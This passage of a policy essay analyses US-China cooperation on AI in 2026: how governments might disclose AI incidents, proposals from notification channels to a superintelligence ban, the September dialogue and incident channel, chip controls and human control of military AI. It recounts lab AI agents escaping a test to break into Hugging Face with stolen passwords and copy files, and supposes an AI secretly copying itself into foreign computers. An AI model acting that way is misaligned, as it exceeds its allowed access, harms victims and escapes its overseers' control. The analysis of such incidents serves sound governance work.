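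The disclosure is only partial evidence of commitment. OpenAI named itself as the source and let outsiders examine what its agents had done. But Hugging Face had already gone public and might have traced the attack on its own, so the case doesn't show what OpenAI would do about an accident that no victim had noticed. The outside check was also limited. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* notes that METR agreed to a brief review of specific questions, not a full investigation of the causes.

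### If the victim had been in China

Suppose the same agents had broken into a company in Hangzhou that hosts AI models for Chinese businesses. Its engineers would see intruders logging in from American computers with stolen passwords. Chinese officials would probably suspect American intelligence, and the true explanation, that a laboratory test had gone out of control, would sound like a cover story.

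Washington would know nothing at first. It could still do something useful on July 16, when the Chinese company announced the attack. Officials could ask every American AI company to search its records and preserve them, and tell Beijing they had done so. That might have brought OpenAI's discovery forward by a day or two. Once OpenAI knew, a government that saw itself as part of one team would disclose roughly the following, perhaps through the AI-incident channel that the two countries agreed on in September, had it existed:

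- **Within hours.** An AI system belonging to an American company was probably responsible, and no government agency ordered the attack. Officials say whether any agents are still running and name someone whom Chinese engineers can call at any time.
- **Within a day.** The Chinese company receives the network addresses, times, stolen passwords and altered files. Its engineers can use these to lock the agents out, and also to check the American story against their own records.
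- **Within three days.** Officials explain how the agents got in, what they copied, where the copies are and who else may be at risk. They also confirm that OpenAI has stopped similar tests.
- **Within a week.** Beijing receives a written account that marks what is still uncertain, and the two governments begin choosing an outside reviewer whom both can accept.

The American government could properly withhold information that would mainly help someone copy the model or attack others. Chinese engineers don't need a copy of the model or details of how OpenAI trained it. They also don't need to know how American spies watch Chinese networks, or about security holes in other companies' software before those companies have fixed them. But the government owes the victim whatever the victim needs to stop the attack, repair the damage and judge whether the danger is over.

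Some information falls on both sides of that line. The agents might have got in through a previously unknown flaw that American intelligence wants to keep using. Telling the company in Hangzhou would mean losing the use of that flaw, but keeping it secret would leave surviving copies of the agents able to use it again. A government that saw itself and the company as part of one team would tell the company, while a government that put national advantage first would be tempted to say only that it was still investigating.

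The copied files are a harder case. If they included work for the Chinese military, American officials would have to seal them and return them unread. Beijing could never confirm that nobody had looked, since anyone can copy a file without leaving a trace on the original. The outcome would therefore depend on whether the officials holding the files felt bound to leave them alone.

Chinese officials, in turn, would have to share enough of the company's records to identify the agents, and hold off on retaliation while they checked the American account. They would also have to forgive honest mistakes in the first reports. If they used the admission mainly for propaganda, the next American company to have such an accident would have a strong reason to keep quiet.

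### Who has to feel it

Laboratory staff would face the first decision in this story, because they would notice the strange messages and could decide not to ask where they came from. Officials would then have a few hours to choose what to tell Beijing. The public would get involved later, but its likely reaction would already influence officials. A president who told China about a valuable security flaw could expect opponents to call it treason. To prevent this, enough American voters would have to see the warning as decent or sensible, though they wouldn't have to feel close to the Chinese.

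Public feeling matters more for restraint and benefit sharing, which test a shared identity over years, than for a warning about an accident, which is over before most people have heard of it. Restraint and benefit sharing cost money every year, and a later government could cancel them.

The July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier* called for international work on pacing AI. More than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies backed it, even though many presumably own shares that a slowdown could make less valuable. So concern about the danger and openness to international restraint extend well beyond a few dissidents at these companies.

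But the signatories made no promises about their own conduct, such as to report an accident against a manager's wishes or to refuse to work on a system they thought unsafe. Someone who feared only for her own children could have signed, so we can't infer from the statement how many of them identify with humanity. We also can't infer anything from it about engineers at Chinese companies, who might take a much greater risk by signing something similar.

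Jacob Coxon gave up more for his views. He resigned from Anthropic in September over what he saw as the industry's disregard for the risk that AI could wipe out humanity, and NDTV reported that he left before his shares had vested. His resignation is better evidence of conviction than a signature, although it comes from one person. But it also means that a worried employee is no longer at the company, where he might have noticed the next accident. For the accident test, employees who stay and speak up are the most valuable, and laws that protect whistleblowers would make that easier.

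Rules can replace a feeling of shared identity in much of this. An engineer who is legally required to report an escape within 24 hours can do so without thinking about humanity. Shared identity matters most where a rule is vague or nobody could detect a violation, as with the sealed files.

### A modest agreement or a ban

Proposals for cooperation range from sharing information about accidents to banning the most powerful AI. Nicolas Miailhe, who helps run informal talks between governments and AI companies, argues in The Korea Times for starting with shared definitions and voluntary steps and adding binding rules later. He wants companies to slow down immediately so that there is time to build systems for verification, independent testing and incident monitoring.

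His precedent is the international response to ozone damage. The Vienna Convention of 1985 gave governments common definitions and a place to compare data, but set no limits on the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Seven weeks later, scientists reported a hole in the layer. Within about two years, governments had agreed on binding limits in the Montreal Protocol, and they could move quickly because they already had the convention to build on.

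This comparison is imperfect because the ozone hole left time to respond, whereas the UN panel's first report warns that clear evidence about AI may come too late to act on. One could also argue that the Hugging Face attack was AI's equivalent of the ozone hole, and that governments have so far responded with declarations.

Andrea Miotti, the founder of the campaign group ControlAI, argues in the online magazine Persuasion that only an international ban on superintelligence would be enough, because no one knows how to control such a system. He thinks governments could enforce a ban because the industry depends on a few companies. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced chips, ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines for making them, and Nvidia in the United States designs most of them. Satellites can spot the largest data centers. Treaty members would use sanctions and export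 controls to pressure any nonmember that tried to build superintelligence. Miotti thinks time is short because better algorithms and smaller chips could make such projects impossible to detect within a few years.

Miotti points out that people once doubted nuclear nonproliferation too, and that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But he is asking the leading powers to give up what they are racing to build, which is closer to the failed plans of 1946 than to nonproliferation. China would also have to accept a control system that relies on chip companies in Taiwan, the Netherlands and the United States. If the ban collapsed, China would be worse off than the United States.

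The two proposals require different amounts of trust. Let *G* be what a country gains from an agreement if its rival complies, and *L* what it loses if its rival cheats, both compared with having no agreement. If the country thinks its rival will comply with probability *p*, joining is worthwhile when *pG* ≥ (1 − *p*)*L*, that is, when *p* ≥ *L* / (*G* + *L*). The values below are invented.

| Agreement | *G* | *L* | Confidence needed |
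|---|---|---|---|
| Notification and common standards | 2 | 1 | 33% |
| Ban without inspection | 10 | 30 | 75% |
| Ban, with inspectors who stop 90% of cheating in time | 10 | 3 | 23% |
| Ban without inspection, if the danger is much greater | 90 | 30 | 25% |

A country that reports its accidents honestly while its rival hides them suffers some embarrassment and can stop at any time, but one that keeps a ban while its rival secretly builds superintelligence could lose everything. But a ban with excellent inspection might need less trust than notification with none. The last row may explain why Miotti is willing to ask for so much. Someone who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone has more to gain from a ban, and can accept a greater risk that the other side will cheat. An official who doubts the danger will want the smaller agreement, or none.

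A government can take some steps whatever its rivals do, so those steps don't require trust. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an American organization that campaigns on AI risk, wants every country to license AI companies and shut them out of its market if they fail basic safety requirements. But a rule that covered only sales would have missed some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because one of the models behind them wasn't on sale yet. Aguirre would therefore require a license before development as well as before release. Only the countries where companies develop frontier AI could enforce the development requirement.

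Governments that want a ban have reason to start on the smaller agreement right away. Inspectors can't report a violation until governments have agreed on what counts as superintelligence, and a government that hides its accidents would probably hide a forbidden project too.

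## How the United States and China combined rivalry and cooperation on AI in 2026

In September 2026 the United States and China began work on a small agreement of this kind, promising to hold regular talks about AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. That autumn, the United States also tightened its chip controls and accused Chinese companies of copying American models, and neither government offered to slow down. The two countries can evidently talk about AI safety while competing, but so far neither has conceded much.

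### What the two governments agreed

The first step came in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi met in Peru and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government included this in its own summary of the meeting.

Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 produced few major new deals, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026). Fudan University (2026) was more hopeful, arguing that the summit had given AI talks "a more pragmatic framework". On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng discussed AI during trade talks in New York, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious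 enough to threaten national security.

Both governments then announced the dialogue and the channel at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their separate statements, which match so closely that negotiators must have agreed on the wording in advance. The main difference is that the White House wrote "super intelligence", or SI, because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence".

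Bessent explained the purpose of the dialogue in a November 10 speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations. The Russian state news agency Sputnik quoted parts of the speech in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment "firmly in command". He also wanted them to avoid misunderstandings and warn each other promptly about serious incidents. Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reports that in September he had named dangers they might plan for, including AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups.

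On November 19, Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen during the APEC summit of Pacific Rim economies, their third meeting of the year. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two leaders had reached an understanding about AI in war.

| Date | Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Nuclear weapons | People control the decision to use them | The same |
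| September 2026 | Regular talks | An "SI Dialogue", meeting next by November | An "AI Dialogue", meeting next in November |
| September 2026 | Warnings | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" |
| November 2026 | Human control | People take part in military decisions, and AI takes no major military action alone | AI always remains under human control |
| November 2026 | Rules | "Joint guardrails" | Closer communication and coordination on safety risks |
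| November 2026 | Nuclear war | It "cannot be won and must never be fought" | The same |

The commitments of 2024 and September 2026 appear in each government's own statements. Only the last row comes from a single joint text, a declaration that Trump and Xi made with President Putin, according to News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). The declaration mainly concerned subjects other than AI, which The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) lists as nuclear risks, reform of the United Nations, energy supplies and the jurisdiction of international courts.

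The evidence for the military understanding and the guardrails comes from statements by American officials. VOA, the American government's broadcaster, notes that no written statement from the talks includes the military understanding. Trump announced the guardrails at a press conference without saying what they would contain or when the two countries would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Xi's remarks in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) concern AI in general and do not mention armies.

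Bessent may still be right, since Chinese leaders often leave details out of their summaries and Xi has supported human control of AI for months. But in September the White House claimed more agreement than Beijing would confirm. It announced that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's text kept the old name and that its foreign ministry would say only that it "respects the US side's wording". Until Beijing describes the military understanding in its own words, we won't know how far it considers itself bound.

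### What "involved" might mean

Bessent's version is also ambiguous. He first said people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". Ships already carry guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because a sailor might react too slowly. The first phrase seems to forbid this, but the second seems to allow it.

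The degree of human involvement can also vary widely. An officer might examine each target before a drone fires, or approve a mission in the morning and let a thousand drones choose targets all day. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments still have to decide which operations count as major, and that neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless the limits are clear. A person would then formally make each decision without really considering it.

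The 2024 commitment on nuclear weapons avoids much of this trouble because it covers one decision, which very few people can make. The 2026 understanding covers far more decisions, but each country commits to less that others could check. Both countries also want more autonomous weapons. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that on September 30 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the American military's use of AI and drones. Liao says China's army wants to use AI to decide faster than its enemies. People will have less time to think as each side plans to fight faster.

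### Copied models and restricted chips

Ahead of the May summit, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). In the month of Xi's state visit, the NSA, CISA and FBI made a more detailed charge in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies allege that these companies have sent millions of requests to American models since late 2024, often through resellers who hid where the requests came from, and used the answers to train their own models. They think the Chinese government probably knew about this.

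This accusation makes it harder to compare testing methods, as Bessent hopes to do, because officials who believe Chinese companies will copy whatever they can will hesitate to share sensitive tests. But if it is true, the two countries also have more reason to share what they learn about failures, because a model trained on another model's answers may pick up some of its faults.

On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in other countries' data centers. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, exporters now need a license to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the customer is headquartered in the United States. The rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. China's Commerce Ministry said it was "strongly dissatisfied" and threatened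 countermeasures.

Some of the same officials ran both policies. Bessent leads the American side of the dialogue, and Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that his department wrote the chip rule with the National Security Council. Kratsios, who had accused China of theft in the spring, supported the dialogue in September provided it did not "drift toward global governance". These officials evidently think the United States can hold China back and exchange warnings with it at the same time.

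The policies affected each other a little. American media reported that Trump had put off tougher chip limits. When reporters asked him shortly before the summit about divisions in his administration, he replied that you don't want to "insult China just before you get there".

Chip controls could also make a later agreement harder to verify. Each new restriction makes depending on foreign chips look riskier, which adds to China's other reasons for making its own. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Chinese companies have ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they are allowed to buy, because they are trying to build their own. If Chinese factories made large numbers of chips, a watchdog of the kind Team Human wants would find chips harder to track than if nearly all of them came from a few suppliers outside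 China.

### Who refused to slow down

Trump told the APEC summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", VOA reported. He also called AI "almost completely good" and said, "We have to be careful." Afterward he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules, but that he would reject any that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". That condition would rule out a long pause in frontier development, which would cost investors at least that much if AI companies are worth what investors believe.

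Beijing's position is harder to establish. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also", according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Xi has asked for AI to stay under human control, which doesn't necessarily mean developing it more slowly. Chinese criticism of Amodei's plan, which included tighter chip controls on China, doesn't prove that Beijing would reject equal limits on both countries, which nobody in Washington has publicly offered.

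### What officials meant by "human"

Officials in both countries often used the word "human", but rarely in the sense that the one-team proposal requires. "Human control" means that a person, rather than a machine, makes the decision. A general who personally orders the bombing of a city has kept human control, even if the bombing kills the people who live there.

At the White House, Xi came closer to an appeal to humanity. According to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*, he said the two countries had the "capability and responsibility" to develop AI for good and make it serve people's well-being. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun later described the dialogue as a pathway to "global AI for good and for all". This language fits China's doctrine of a shared future, which emphasizes states and the UN.

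The theme of Bessent's speech was that two major countries could compete and still manage risks that threatened them both. According to Mint, he also warned against illusions about their differences.

Trump talked mostly about friendship. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, he told Xi, "As long as you and I are in charge ..." A bond between two leaders can help start a negotiation, but it does not connect their peoples. Trump also has only two years left in office, so an incident channel should work best when the people using it have never met.

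Bessent's tone changed when he spoke to American viewers. On CNBC he said of the race, "We must stay ahead." He also called Chinese models dangerous and blamed them for "any SI-based attack that you see". That was wrong, since OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. Bessent will one day have to tell Beijing about an American accident, and he made that harder by telling Americans that only Chinese models cause attacks.

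While in China, Trump denounced globalist regulation. At a press conference in Washington, he announced the guardrails and warned that AI might be "too super", but he also said, "whoever wins SI wins", so his words were not simply conciliatory abroad and tough at home.

Chinese and American audiences heard opposite explanations for the talks. Before the dialogue existed, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted it because it feared losing its lead, according to Asia Times (2026). Trump said the United States had entered his November trip from "unmatched economic and diplomatic strength". Each story makes the talks easier to defend at home. It may also make concessions harder, because a government will struggle to explain giving something up after telling its people that its rival needs the talks more.

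### How each position would explain the record

Of the arguments for cooperation, the one based on shared danger best fits the record. Palme wanted rivals to keep talking about survival whatever their other disputes. In November, despite spying allegations surrounding Nvidia's former chief executive, the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI on the day a new chip rule took effect. Bessent said the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition".

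However, both leaders had other reasons to meet. Their trade truce expires on January 10, 2027. Trump wanted China to buy more American farm products, and Beijing wanted to keep the chip controls from tightening. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, called Trump "Xi's best option". Talks on AI may therefore have been an easy way to improve relations before bargaining over chips and trade. If so, the talks could end when the bargaining does, even though the danger from AI remains.

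Advocates of a national lead could say that events followed their advice. The Heritage Foundation expected future meetings to limit risks and test China's commitments without ending the competition, which is roughly what happened. In early December Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said the United States was not trying to strangle China but insisted on "a favorable balance of power" in the region, according to The Korea Times. He presented American strength and a willingness to make deals as parts of one policy. This record supports the claim that a country can talk while staying ahead, but it provides no evidence for Amodei's further claim that a leader will use its lead to slow down.

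People who put humanity first would find some encouragement in two rival leaders talking about keeping AI under control, but they would also notice that other countries were missing from the conversation. Trump described the guardrails as something for "the two of us", so a Kenyan farmer would have no say in them, though they might protect him. Two governments can often agree faster than 190, and most countries would benefit if the two leading developers became more careful. But those two could agree to accept a risk that everyone else would refuse.

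Critics who distrust the word "humanity" could point to the way each government described the dialogue. Kratsios said it must not lead to global governance, while Guo called it an important pathway to global governance with the UN at the center. Both can support a meeting or two on these terms. They will disagree as soon as someone proposes adding a third country or asking the UN to help define an incident. (Critics who think concern should extend beyond our species will find nothing here about animals or the interests of AI systems.)

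### A warning channel in a real emergency

These explanations are all hard to rule out so far, because holding a meeting requires little of either government. The first test may be an incident. The White House has not said what counts as an incident, and Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody knows what each side would have to tell the other. Military officers have an easier task when they discuss dangerous encounters between ships and aircraft, as they did in Shanghai on November 18–20, because both crews can see that they nearly collided.

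Computer failures during the week of the Shenzhen summit showed how confusing an AI incident could be. The Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026) reported that they grounded flights across the United States and interrupted banking at JPMorgan Chase, services at Apple and the internal communications of the National Security Agency. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that no state had attacked and that companies were updating old systems. Senator Mark Warner said AI had contributed indirectly, by finding so many security flaws that everyone had to fix them at once. Herbert Lin, a security scholar at Stanford University, thought a common cause was very unlikely but could not rule it out.

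If American officials had suspected China, a channel that carried only reassurances would have done little to prevent retaliation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they thought there was a 20% chance that China's government was responsible. An innocent government would always deny it and a guilty one would deny it 95% of the time, so a denial would lower their estimate only to about 19% (0.19 ÷ 0.99). An innocent government could also send network records supporting its denial 60% of the time, while a guilty one could fake them 5% of the time. If Beijing sent such records with its denial, the estimate would fall to about 2% (0.01 ÷ 0.49).

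The channel may not have been ready that week, since Bessent had said on November 10 that the governments were still establishing it. Even when a line works, the other side may not answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. If both governments used the AI channel during a crisis and sent each other evidence, this would support the view that rivals cooperate when they share a danger. It wouldn't show that they share an identity, because each would benefit from avoiding retaliation over a mistake.

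### What would separate the explanations

A disclosure that went against a country's own interests could reveal more about its motives. Suppose an American laboratory discovered that one of its AI systems had secretly copied itself into Chinese computers, and Beijing would almost certainly never find out. If Washington warned Beijing anyway, fear of being caught would not explain the warning. Washington might be concerned for Chinese people, but it might also fear that the copies would spread back to the United States. To tell these motives apart, we would need a case where the danger could hurt only China.

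The public might not learn about such a warning for decades. Both governments could want to keep it secret, so the lack of any public case so far is only weak evidence that none has occurred.

Inspection would help distinguish arguments based on shared danger from arguments for an American lead, because someone who mainly wants the United States to win would gladly inspect Chinese data centers but object to Chinese inspectors in American ones. Washington already learns something about where chips go from export license applications, but Beijing did not agree to this and learns nothing in return. If each country let the other's experts watch a safety test at one of its own laboratories, both would give up some secrecy to gain confidence. Bessent's plan to compare testing methods could lead to such visits, though so far he has described only an exchange of practices.

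Restraint by the side that is ahead would be the strongest evidence, and American officials say that side is the United States. Trump told Fox News that his country was "leading in AI by a lot", and Bessent said it was "obviously" ahead. But an American slowdown alone would be ambiguous, because under Amodei's argument for a lead, the United States would also slow down once its lead was large enough. Delaying chip limits before a summit is no substitute for a slowdown, since it leaves American companies free to develop AI as fast as they like.

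That slowdown may never come. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, a researcher at the institute GovAI, describes asking people in Washington how large a lead over China would be enough and getting no clear answer. Qian argues that Americans mistake China's ambitions for achievements and its resources for capabilities, so they keep expecting it to catch up even when tests of AI models show it months behind. If that is right, tighter chip controls could widen the American lead without making officials feel safe enough to slow down.

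Trump and Xi plan to meet again in December at a Group of 20 summit in Miami, a few weeks before their trade truce expires. It is still unclear whether the AI dialogue held its promised November round, or whether the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen was meant to count as that round. If the truce collapses but officials keep meeting about AI, trade diplomacy will no longer explain those meetings.
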